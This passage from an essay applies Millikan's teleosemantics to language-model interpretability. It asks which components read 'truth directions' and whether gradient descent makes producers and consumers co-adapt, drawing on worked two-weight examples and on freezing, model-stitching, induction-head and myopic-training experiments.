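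They showed how this could work in a model with one attention head and no MLP. Each text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, and the attributes are either both correct or both random. The head adds a vector for the attribute the model has learned for the first subject and subtracts one for the attribute the text gives. If the attributes match, the vectors largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector in the stream than if they don't match. As with entropy neurons, the final normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. The model is therefore more confident in what it has learned about the second subject when the first attribute was correct.

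When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a version of this model in full, a linear probe could separate true from false texts only after the normalisation. Before it, true and false texts differed in the length of the vector rather than its position along a line. So the normalisation does not read the truth direction that a researcher would find in this model.

They don't expect large models to work in exactly this way, but they found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even when the preceding sentences were false. The model was completing sentences, not labelling them as true or false, so the direction can affect ordinary text prediction as well as true/false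 judgments.

But the two uses succeed under different conditions. A verdict is right if it matches whether the statement is true, while a change in confidence helps if the next statement is as reliable as the last one. Suppose a leaflet on common mistakes states a myth and then corrects it. A component that labels the myth as false succeeds, but one that treats the myth as a sign of an unreliable text makes the model less confident just before a true statement. If both read the same feature, it represents something like "this statement is false" for the first component and "this text is unreliable" for the second.

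### Which components use truth directions?

More recent work makes it less likely that a single direction serves every use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separate true from false across many domains, and others that do so in only one, such as logic or fiction. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers more strongly, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse at this. The general direction may therefore have no consumer, at least for this task, even though a probe can read it.

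*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) shows how components could use the same direction differently. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction taken from affirmative statements ranked a true statement above a false one 98 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent of the time when the statements were negated, so it nearly always reversed their order. A neuron that read only this direction would respond to whether the subject and predicate belong together, as "Sun" and "star" do. A component that also read whether the statement contained a negation could combine the two to work out whether the statement was true.

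Across 14 small models, Vicidomini also found that attention contributed more to the truth direction than MLP layers did at the depth where truth was easiest to read. One layer later, the MLP layers wrote against that direction. These results identify components that write or weaken the feature, but they don't establish that the MLP layers read it, because a layer could write against a direction without reading it.

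The best evidence that different outputs can have separate readers comes from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026). The study tested models that assess texts with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". In one case, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Using a form of attribution patching, the study found components shared by both formats, followed by late heads specific to each. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels.

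They then tested whether the shared components were also needed for factual knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B they disabled one head and nine MLP layers, and the model's accuracy on a set of true-or-false factual claims went from 81.5 to 84 per cent. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components reduced it to 48 per cent on average. But in Gemma-3-12B, disabling the shared components reduced accuracy on medical questions from 79 to 18 per cent, compared with 56 per cent after random removals. Whether judgment and factual recall use different components seems to depend on the model. The judgments concerned qualities such as grammar and similarity, so these results don't identify the readers of a truth direction.

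A probe's label for a direction can be far from what the direction does to the output. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) looked for directions that separate mathematical questions a model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. They could decode this difference from most attention heads, but steering the heads where it was easiest to decode cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of problems from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent. Choosing heads whose directions promoted the first tokens typical of correct answers instead raised accuracy on another set by an average of 16 percentage points across three models. One such token was "To", which the model used to begin working out the answer instead of just stating one. Going by a probe, these directions represent "the model will answer correctly", but their effect through the unembedding is more like an instruction to start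 a derivation.

### If verdicts and continuations have different readers

There is some reason to expect a model to use at least partly different readers for a true-or-false answer and for ordinary continuation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that checking a fact usually means choosing between a few tokens, while generating one means choosing from the whole vocabulary at every step. Gemma-3-12B seems to use different late heads even for a rating and a yes-or-no label.

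If different components read a truth direction when the model labels statements and when it continues text, the model could label a statement false and then continue the text as if it were true, even with both sets of components working correctly. An intervention that made the model answer TRUE might also leave the rest of its writing unchanged. Researchers who wanted to use the direction to make a model's writing more truthful would have to test it on writing, not only on TRUE and FALSE answers.

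The four answers would describe such a model differently. If the feature has a separate content for each set of readers, it could represent the truth of a statement for one set and the reliability of the text for the other. If its content is a condition shared by all readers, that condition would have to explain both uses, and the leaflet on common mistakes shows why this is difficult. If the most important reader determines the content, that reader would probably be the one used for ordinary continuation, because language models do far more continuation than labelling in training. The "truth direction" would then represent the reliability of the text, even when the model uses it to answer TRUE or FALSE. On the last answer, it would be indeterminate which of the two the direction represents.

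Path patching could test whether the same components read the truth direction when the model labels statements as true or false and when it continues a text. A researcher would use the same statements for both tasks and change the truth direction only in the inputs to selected heads and neurons. If changing one set of inputs altered the labels but not the continuations, and changing another set did the reverse, different components would be reading the direction in each task. If the same inputs mattered for both, the researcher would still need to find out whether those components respond to truth or to reliability, using texts where the truth of one statement is a poor guide to the truth of the next.

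## The argument over backpropagation and Millikan's condition

Even if path patching identified every component that reads a truth direction, Millikan's theory would count one of them as a consumer only if it met the co-adaptation condition. This condition requires training to have shaped that component and the layers that write the direction to work with each other.

Gradient descent shapes the components of a transformer. After each batch of training text, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in this process reproduces or dies, so it is disputed whether it resembles evolution closely enough to give components functions. The dispute is partly about what "function" should mean, but it also depends on how a producer's weights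 and a reader's weights affect each other during training. A network with two weights is enough to show this interaction.

### What the condition requires

The co-adaptation condition combines four requirements, and a system can meet some of them without the others.

Producer and consumer must be distinct devices, but they can belong to the same organism. According to *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Millikan has always applied the theory to mental representations as well as animal signals. Tied embeddings are a harder case, because the same matrix both produces and reads a feature that passes straight from the embedding to the logits.

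Each device also needs a history in which its effects helped to shape it. A network's weights start out random, and a weight that happens to be useful at initialization has no function on this account until training has kept or changed it because of what it does.

The two devices must also depend on each other. A tree and a person who tells its age from its rings don't meet this condition, because the tree grows the rings whether or not anyone looks at them.

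Finally, producer and consumer must share a standard of success, at least in part. Artiga argues that senders would stop signalling if they gained nothing from the receivers' response, and that receivers would come to ignore signals that didn't benefit them. This requires only that each side benefits from what the other does, and that this benefit is part of the reason the mechanism exists. The two sides can still compete, suffer avoidable losses and do their jobs less well than they might. Artiga contrasts this with a stricter definition from the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, on which two animals have a common interest only if they rank the possible outcomes in the same order.

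### Two weights trained together

Suppose a producer multiplies an input x by a weight a, which gives a feature of strength ax. A consumer (assuming for now that it deserves the name) multiplies this strength by its own weight b to give the network's output. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target t:

L = ½ (abx − t)²

Differentiating with respect to each weight gives the two gradients:

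∂L/∂a = (abx − t) × b × x

∂L/∂b = (abx − t) × a × x

Each gradient is the product of the error, the input and the other weight. The standard update rule, set out in *Gradient descent*, subtracts a step size times the gradient from the old weight.

Let a and b both be 0.5, with an input of 1, a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The output is 0.25 and the error is −0.75, so both gradients are −0.375 and both weights rise to 0.5375. Further steps bring both weights to 1, where the output matches the target and both gradients are zero.

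If b is frozen at 0.5, a takes the same first step but has to make up the whole difference, so it ends at 2. This adaptation is one-sided, because the producer adjusts to the consumer while the consumer stays fixed. If a is frozen instead, b ends at 2. A probe is in the same position as b in this second case, and so is any component that engineers add to a finished model without retraining the rest.

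When both weights are trained, how each one changes depends on the other. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the consumer doesn't use the feature, so a has a gradient of zero and the first step changes only b, to 0.1. The producer can't start adapting until the consumer has begun to use the feature, so a first changes at the second step, to 1.009.

If both weights start at −0.5, they end at −1. The feature then has the opposite sign, but the output is still correct because the consumer's weight has also changed sign. Combining the producer from one network with the consumer from the other gives an output of −1 instead of 1. The producer and consumer work together only if they were trained to the same sign convention, which is very close to what Millikan means by signals and responses that are tailored to each other.

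### The residual path and further readers

In a transformer, a feature can also reach the output without passing through the later component. Suppose the unembedding reads the feature directly with a fixed weight of 1, and the later component adds its own contribution:

output = ax + abx = a(1 + b)x

∂L/∂a = error × (1 + b) × x

The producer now has a gradient even when b is zero, so it can learn to write a useful feature that the later component ignores. With the same starting values as before, the output is 0.75 and the error is −0.25. The weight a again rises by 0.0375, but 0.025 of this comes from the direct path and 0.0125 from the path through the later component, so both paths have shaped the producer.

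With several readers, the gradients sum at the producer. Suppose a is 1 and two readers each have a weight of 0.5, but one should output 1 and the other 0.1. Both output 0.5, so their errors are −0.5 and 0.4:

∂L/∂a = (−0.5 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = −0.25 + 0.2 = −0.05

The two contributions nearly cancel, so a rises only to 1.005, while one reader's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the other's falls to 0.46. The readers do almost all the adapting, although the producer was just as free to change. End-to-end training therefore allows the producer and its readers to adapt to each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they adapt equally, or even that the producer changes noticeably for any particular reader.

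### The case that training meets the condition

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues more fully that in both evolution and learning, something receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback on those outputs determines which of its characteristics persist. If a characteristic persists because it has some effect, its function is to have that effect.

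Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of internal activity correlates with pictures of pandas, so training tends to preserve the later weights through which that pattern leads to the answer "panda". These weights have their values partly because an internal state carried information about pandas, and Millikan's theory requires a consumer to have this kind of history.

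Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody would say that its function is to poison people. Butlin follows Shea in holding that learning from feedback can give things functions, but that not every process that preserves things for their effects can. Learning is included because it builds up complex adaptations and lets a system reach the same outcome in varied circumstances. Learning processes also have functions themselves, which come from evolution or from their designers.

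Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text has goals, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. The model could still have consumers, because Millikan's condition concerns functions, and something can have a function without having goals, as a heart does.

On this view, the two-weight network meets all four requirements. The producer and the consumer are separate, feedback has shaped each, and each one's gradient contains the other's weight. They also share more than Artiga's theory requires. Any pair of values for a and b has a single loss, so no outcome is better for one weight and worse for the other. This satisfies even Maynard Smith and Harper's stricter definition.

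### No copies to select among

A follower of Millikan could object that nothing here has been selected. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners have offspring with similar hearts. Training adjusts one network from beginning to end, and a weight of 0.5375 isn't a descendant of a weight of 0.5 that did better than its rivals.

Gradient descent doesn't try out alternatives. A rat presses a lever again because an earlier press produced food, but the weight a rises to 0.5375 because of how the loss *would* respond to a slightly larger value, which the network has never had. This difference seems real but limited. The gradient for b contains ax, the strength the feature had on the training text, so the consumer changes because of what the producer did. Weights that give the right output also stay unchanged because they give it.

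One reply comes from Millikan's own theory, which allows a device to derive its function from whatever produced it, as a newly invented bee dance does. Engineers designed gradient descent to lower the loss by changing weights, so the changed weights could derive the function of lowering the loss. Millikan adds that producing devices sometimes work under poor conditions and make items that can't do their job, which would cover a component left half-formed by a bad training run. Roloff describes the wider dispute in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, where critics hold that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits with no selection history of their own.

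One of those critics, the philosopher Justin Garson, would drop the need for copies. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a function as the activity that contributed to a trait's differential reproduction *or* retention within a population. A trait only has to last better than some alternative because of what it does to count as differentially retained.

Garson's main example is competition between synapses. If researchers cover one eye of a newborn kitten, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and they don't recover when the cover comes off. If both eyes are covered, the neurons keep responding to both, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. Synapses that serve the open eye must drive out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they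 survived. Synapses don't reproduce, but their history, like a heart's, explains why they are there, separates their function from their accidental effects and allows for malfunction. Garson therefore sees no principled reason to restrict functions to things that make copies of themselves.

Gradient descent may not qualify even on this account. Garson argues that Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when one neuron frequently activates another, doesn't create new functions by itself because nothing competes. When two weights rise together from 0.5 to 1, the change looks much more like Hebbian strengthening than like the competition in the kitten's cortex.

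Two paths compete whenever they can do the same job. Suppose the output is a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, with an input and a target of 1. Both weights on the first path start at 0.5, and both on the second start at 0.1. All four weights grow by the same proportion at each step because they share a single error. They stop growing when the error reaches zero, with the first pair at about 0.98 and the second at about 0.20. The first path supplies 96 per cent of the output. The second path's weights would have reached 1 if it had been alone, so they stayed small because the first path removed most of the error.

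This is also the kind of interaction that Garson requires of a population. Rocks on a beach differ in how long they last, but hardness isn't their function, because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's. Even in a pile, each rock affects only its neighbours. For a pyramid of ten rocks, Garson counts 18 interacting pairs out of a possible 45, a score of 0.4, and concludes that the pile is at best barely a population. Paths that share an error would score 1, because each affects all the others. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends this appeal to populations against critics, and describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing.

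The weaker path persists, though, whereas the losing synapses disappear. Weight decay, which many training runs include, brings training a little closer to Garson's example, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the loss gradient counteracts it. If the original two-weight network has a decay rate of 0.1, both weights settle at about 0.95. The producer's weight, a, stays there because the consumer is using the feature. If someone then sets the consumer's weight, b, to zero and keeps it there, a decays to about 0.13 after 200 steps.

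Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions and doesn't claim it covers artefacts, so applying it to a transformer extends it. But the argument for dropping the requirement for copies doesn't seem to depend on whether the system is alive. Someone who accepts it for synapses needs some other reason to reject it for weights, and the lack of outright elimination is a fairly weak reason.

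### One loss for every component

If training confers functions, it could confer them on a network's components even though the loss measures only the whole network's prediction. Evolution also favours or eliminates whole organisms, yet hearts and kidneys have functions of their own. Backpropagation is in one way more discriminating than evolution, since it calculates a separate gradient for every weight. An organism with a good heart and bad kidneys may leave no offspring, whereas gradient descent can change one component a great deal and leave another almost untouched.

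A more troublesome version of the objection is that all the components would have the same function, to lower the loss. A useful description of a component's function has to be more specific, just as a heart's function is to pump blood and not merely to help the animal survive. The obvious candidate for a head's function is the effect through which its weights lowered the loss, such as copying a name. One head may have several such effects in different texts, and Artiga notes that a trait can have many functions at once.

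But gradients are computed for individual weights and don't show which weights form a device. Training may have shaped part of one head together with parts of two others, as the decomposition studies suggest. In that case the group has the history that Millikan's theory requires. Asking for the function of a single head would then be like asking for the function of the left half of a heart. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that heads are the consumers, but not to doubt that training produces consumers of some kind.

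The shared standard of success also limits what the components could have the function of representing. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is difficult to find functions directed at things in the world in a model's initial training, where the task is usually just to predict missing words. If so, producers and consumers could cooperate perfectly and still have no function that concerns anything beyond text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites opposing evidence that language models build internal representations that help with prediction, for example of the state of a game board. A component that uses the represented position of the pieces to predict legal moves succeeds because the representation is accurate, even though the loss scores only the moves. This disagreement is about the content of features and does not affect the co-adaptation condition.

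### Accidental readers

Gradient descent may shape a feature for one reader while another uses it by accident. The second reader would then be like the jumping spider, which is not a consumer of the wolf spider's display under Millikan's theory.

But training can change the relationship between the producer and an accidental reader. It tends to weaken a harmful reader, while a useful reader gains weight and so has more influence on the producer. If the error stays the same, a reader whose weight has grown from 0.01 to 0.5 contributes fifty times as much to the producer's gradient. Accidental reading therefore tends to become cooperation, unless the producer is frozen or no error is left to correct by the time the reader appears.

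Even then, the influence may be tiny. Suppose a model uses a truth direction to continue ordinary text a thousand times for every time it labels a statement true or false, and the gradients are about equally large. The readers that produce the labels then account for about 0.1 per cent of the pressure on the producer. Artiga requires only that the benefit *partly* explain why the mechanism exists, and sets no minimum. It would be strange for a 0.1 per cent share to settle what a feature represents, and almost as strange to disregard a 49 per cent share. Garson suggests that being a population could be a matter of degree, and the same may be true of being a consumer.

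A researcher can also be an accidental writer of a feature. If she adds a truth direction to the stream, later components respond to it as they would to the model's own feature, much as fireflies of one species respond to a predator that imitates their flash. Artiga's comparison with the clump of larvae suggests that the added vector represents nothing and only causes a mistake. But Artiga also describes how imitations could have content without giving up the requirement of cooperation. A copied flash might belong to the same kind as the original, because any change in the original would tend to cause a matching change in the copy. A vector calculated from the model's own activations fits this description rather well. On that view, adding the vector while the model processes a false statement makes the stream misrepresent the statement as true.

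The sum at the producer could be used to measure how much each reader matters. At every step of plain gradient descent, the change in a is exactly the total of the changes due to each reader and to the direct path. Someone who recorded these amounts throughout training could work out how much of the producer's final weight came through each reader. The optimisers that researchers use for large models rescale each step according to recent gradients, which makes the calculation harder but still possible.

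Even a large share wouldn't prove that the reader was necessary for the producer to learn the feature. In the two-path network, the stronger path accounts for nearly all of the output, but the weaker path would have produced the same output without it. Similarly, a producer might have learned the same feature because of its other readers. Testing this would require retraining the network with that reader missing or frozen.

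## Experiments on whether producers and consumers adapt together

Several groups have retrained networks with one part missing, frozen or cut off from the gradient. They were usually studying questions unrelated to content, but their results bear on the co-adaptation condition. If a consumer simply adjusts to whatever its producer writes, a consumer trained after its producer is finished should do as well as one trained alongside it. If the two adapt to each other, training them separately may reduce performance.

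In the two-weight network, both weights adapt in ordinary training, but freezing either one left the final output just as good. So a loss of performance after freezing is evidence of mutual adaptation, but the absence of a loss is only weak evidence against it.

### Retraining the readers on frozen writers

The oldest of these experiments predates the transformer. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer image network on half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then froze the first few layers, gave the later layers new random weights, and retrained the later layers on the same photographs.

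The original network labelled 62.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The retrained network did just as well with one or two frozen layers, worse with three, and worse still with four or five. With six or seven, it did nearly as well as the original. When the early layers could also keep learning, the drop disappeared.

In every case, the original later layers would have restored the full 62.5 per cent, but gradient descent couldn't find new ones that used the frozen features as well. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. In their network, every gradient that reached layer 4 came through layer 5, so the writers must have adapted to their readers. The experiment shows that this adaptation affected how well the retrained readers performed. We can't assume the same of a transformer, where the residual stream gives the writers another source of gradients.

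The closest experiment on a transformer is in an appendix to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). Their model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and must predict that character's label. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. Induction heads in the second layer learn to find the earlier copy of the character by reading what previous-token heads in the first layer have written.

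Singh and colleagues froze the trained first layers of three such models, which differed in their random starting weights, and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three first layers contained working previous-token heads. The new second layer always began with the starting weights of one of the three models, and it learned much faster on that model's first layer than on either of the others.

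The first layer had probably adapted to those starting weights during training, and so wrote its features in directions that the second layer already tended to read. The two-weight network shows the same effect. When the producer's weight is frozen at 1 and the consumer's is reset to 0.5, the error falls below 0.05 after 22 steps. When the producer comes from the other network, where its weight ended at −1, the consumer's weight has to change sign first, and reaching the same error takes 33 steps.

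This result is some of the most direct evidence that a writer adapts to its reader, because the experiment varied only which first layer the second layer received. But it used a single set of starting weights for the second layer, and Singh and colleagues mention the result mainly as a reason not to freeze weights in their other experiments.

### Joining networks that never trained together

Freezing tests whether a new reader can learn to use old features. Model stitching tests whether an existing reader can use features from a network that it never trained with. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connected the early layers of one image network, B, to the later layers of another, A. They kept both networks frozen and trained only a simple linear layer between them. They then measured:

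stitching penalty = error of (B's early layers → stitching layer → A's later layers) − error of A

For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was low wherever the join was, at most about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the early layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was high, particularly for joins near the output, so the stitching layer alone did not produce the low penalties.

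In the two-weight example, a stitching weight of −1 is enough to connect the producer of one network to the consumer of the other, so the consumer is specific only to its producer's sign convention. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that much the same is true of whole networks. The networks' consumers seem to depend far more on the directions in which features arrive, which differ between training runs, than on any peculiarity in what the features track.

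Later layers could even work better with early layers they hadn't trained with. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and early layers from epoch 160 of a training run improved the same network's later layers from epoch 80. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) So early layers can improve and still work with later layers that haven't adapted to the change, at least once a linear layer has translated between them.

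Bansal and colleagues also trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained only the layers in between on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the ordinary network's, so the middle layers adapted quite well to fixed writers and fixed readers at once. This is slightly at odds with the 2014 result, although the networks and images were different.

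Later work casts doubt on what a low penalty means. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched very different models, some trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, into networks trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Even random noise worked if it was clustered. Presumably the later layers work as long as each class arrives in a different region of their input space, and if the noise already has one cluster per class, a linear layer can move each cluster to the right region. The later layers can then give correct answers from features unrelated to digits or photographs.

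*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes part of the problem to how researchers train the stitching layer. Training it to produce correct answers is too permissive, because it can exploit quirks in the later layers. It can be too strict to train it to reproduce the activations that the later layers normally receive, because this penalises differences that have no effect on those layers. As a compromise, the paper trains the stitching layer to make the activations inside the later layers match their normal values.

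For language models, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the strict method. They trained a matrix and a shift to map the residual stream of one model onto that of a larger or smaller relative, without any training on the next-token loss. They then ran the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, with these losses:

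| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller writes, larger reads | Larger writes, smaller reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The later layers of GPT-2 medium predict almost as well from GPT-2 small's features as GPT-2 small does. The stitching layer had no access to the right answers, so this is hard to explain as the kind of trick that works with clustered noise. But every combination did worse than either model alone, and the larger models' features never helped a smaller model's later layers the way better features had helped the image networks. Chen and colleagues infer that the two models use their streams in ways that a linear map can't fully reconcile. The strict training may also account for some of the drop in performance.

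Their transfers of single directions were similarly uneven. A direction that makes Gemma-2 2B answer in another language often had the same effect after being mapped into the 9B model, but the transfer worked well for one group of languages and poorly for the other. So a reader may be quite specific to its producer for one feature and hardly at all for another, and an average over the whole stream hides this difference.

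### How the parts of an induction circuit form

Stitching compares trained networks, so it gives only indirect evidence of how their parts came to fit together. In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues intervened during training. They first removed consumers in the simplest way, disabling all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. They repeated this with each head as the one left active, and every version still learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full model.

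The previous-token feature therefore needs a reader in order to form, but any of the eight induction heads will do. Heads in the finished model were also partly interchangeable. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each of them alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Deleting the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. If these writers and readers adapted to each other, they did so as two groups rather than in individual pairs.

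Singh and colleagues then asked why the ability appears so suddenly. Early in training, the model picks at random between the two labels in its context and is right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rises quickly to 99.99 per cent. To find out what caused the delay, they kept only the strongest induction head and set some of the circuit's activations to their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping.

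When the researchers supplied a perfect first layer, the sudden improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. With perfect copying of the label, it took about 50,000, after a shorter plateau. When they supplied everything needed to attend to the right label, leaving only the copying to learn, the plateau vanished and the loss fell smoothly from the start. The curve was also nearly smooth when they supplied the first layer and the copying, leaving only the induction head's matching of queries to keys. They conclude that the first layer, the matching and the copying delay one another's learning.

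The reason is the same as in the two-weight network. Suppose the output is abcx, the input x and the target are both 1, and the step size is 0.1. If all three weights start at 0.1, the gradient for a contains the product bc, which is 0.01, so the first step raises a by only about 0.001. If b and c started at 1 instead, the first step would raise a by 0.09, about 90 times as much. Each part improves slowly until the others have improved, which produces the plateau, and then they all improve together.

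These results fit the co-adaptation condition well. Without intervention, the parts of this circuit adapt to each other as they form, and each part's progress depends on how well the others work. But the results also show that a reader doesn't require a writer that adapts to it, since matching and copying both developed faster with a perfect, unchanging first layer than with one that was still learning.

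Clamping does not show whether the writers would form without any influence from their readers. In an induction circuit, that influence can be cut off because the reader usually uses the feature at a later position than the one where the writer writes it.

### Blocking the gradient from later positions

In ordinary training, the stream at each position receives two kinds of gradient:

gradient at position i = gradient from the prediction at i + gradients from all later predictions

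Gradients from predictions at later positions reach a feature's producers through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed these gradients, a method they call myopic training. When a head attends to an earlier position, it uses a copy of the residual stream there, and no gradient passes through the copy. The head's key and value weights still learn how best to read it, so consumers at later positions can adapt to the producers, but the producers get no gradient from those consumers. Adaptation between positions is therefore one-sided, while adaptation within a position remains mutual because the gradient from the prediction there is intact.

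Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a feature might be useful at later positions. In *pre-caching*, the model computes a feature because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes a feature for its current prediction, and the feature also happens to help later. Myopic training rules out pre-caching, so the resulting rise in loss measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

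The first experiment used a task that strongly favours pre-caching. The input at each position is a random number x. The right answer is sometimes x itself and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The current number's sine is never needed for the current answer, but a two-layer model can do the task much more easily if it computes each sine in advance. When 30 per cent of the answers were sums, ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.003. Myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes detected the current number's sine in the ordinary model's stream after the first layer.

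The results for language were different. A model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on passages of 64 tokens, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions reached 5.33. So readers that adapted to writers, without influencing them in return, gained about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The ordinary model also seemed to give up little accuracy on current predictions to help later ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a second model to make only current predictions from the ordinary model's past states, its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

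In the same comparison on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. These models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so they began with whatever features that training had given them for later use. The experiment may therefore understate how much myopic training from scratch would have hurt their performance.

If a feature is a breadcrumb, it would have formed even without the head that reads it at a later position. In ordinary training, that head still sends back a gradient that helps maintain and adjust the feature, and blocking the gradient removes this influence. Wu and colleagues' result shows that most of what later readers use in a small language model could have arisen without them, but it doesn't show that they had no part in shaping it.

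### Which gradients produce a feature

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) extends the analysis from whole models to individual features. It also adds a third source, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps the prediction at one position will tend to appear at others where it doesn't help.

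One of their tasks needs something very close to an induction head. The first part of each sequence is random, and the second part consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first. To solve the task, a model needs an early head to mark the positions just after each "A" and a later head to find those marks. The marks don't help predict the next token during the random part. Two-layer models with myopic training couldn't learn the task at all.

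In the induction case, the reader develops quickly once the writer is in place, but the writer doesn't develop without a gradient from the reader, because nothing else in the task rewards writing the feature. For this feature at least, the reader's use of it is a large part of why it exists, as Millikan's condition requires.

Rofin and colleagues also found that myopic training raised loss on natural text more than it had in the 2024 experiment. Very small models trained on simple children's stories reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 without gradients from later positions, though the texts and models differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-2. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. Grammar helps predict the very next word, so the components that write these features can learn to do so without gradients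 from later positions. A feature for how far into the story the passage began owed more of its early development to later predictions.

To work out where a feature came from, researchers trained a model, found the feature's direction in the final version, and then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data. At every step they split the update into contributions from the immediate prediction, later predictions and shared weights, and calculated how far each moved the feature towards its final form. The model predicted legal moves in the board game Othello and represented the state of each square. For squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, the immediate prediction's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 2.7 on the researchers' scale. Later predictions contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and shared weights between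 2.9 and 9.9. So shared weights did more than later predictions to produce features that weren't immediately useful.

Circuit sharing makes it harder to tell which components adapted to which. A head that reads one of these features at move 30 may be using something the model learned to compute because it helped with predictions at quite different points in the game. The writer's weights adapted to readers of that type. That may be enough for Millikan's account, since it assigns proper functions to types of device rather than to single occasions.

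Retraining Gemma-2 2B would have been too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues removed its features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features that mattered much more for later predictions were often about code or formal structure. Surprisingly, they were also *less* useful for predicting tokens several places ahead from the current stream. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of such predictions. It is also a reason for caution about *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which found information about much later tokens in models trained on a task that requires it, because such information can be present in the stream without any writer having adapted to a reader at those later positions.

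### When two sets of readers compete

A writer whose output is used for both the current prediction and later positions has two sets of readers, which may require different information. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether this dual role hurts performance. They inserted an extra token after every ordinary one. The model makes its predictions at the extra positions, and beyond a window of 64 tokens, later positions can attend only to the ordinary ones. Writers at ordinary positions can therefore specialize in the information that later readers use.

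Adding extra tokens so that separate states made the predictions and served later positions lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 for a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 for one with 1.68 billion. A control version had the same extra tokens, but later positions relied on them, so the same states had to do both jobs. Its loss was lower than a standard transformer's but about 0.02 higher than that of the version with separate roles, which suggests that some of the gain came from the extra computation and some from the separation.

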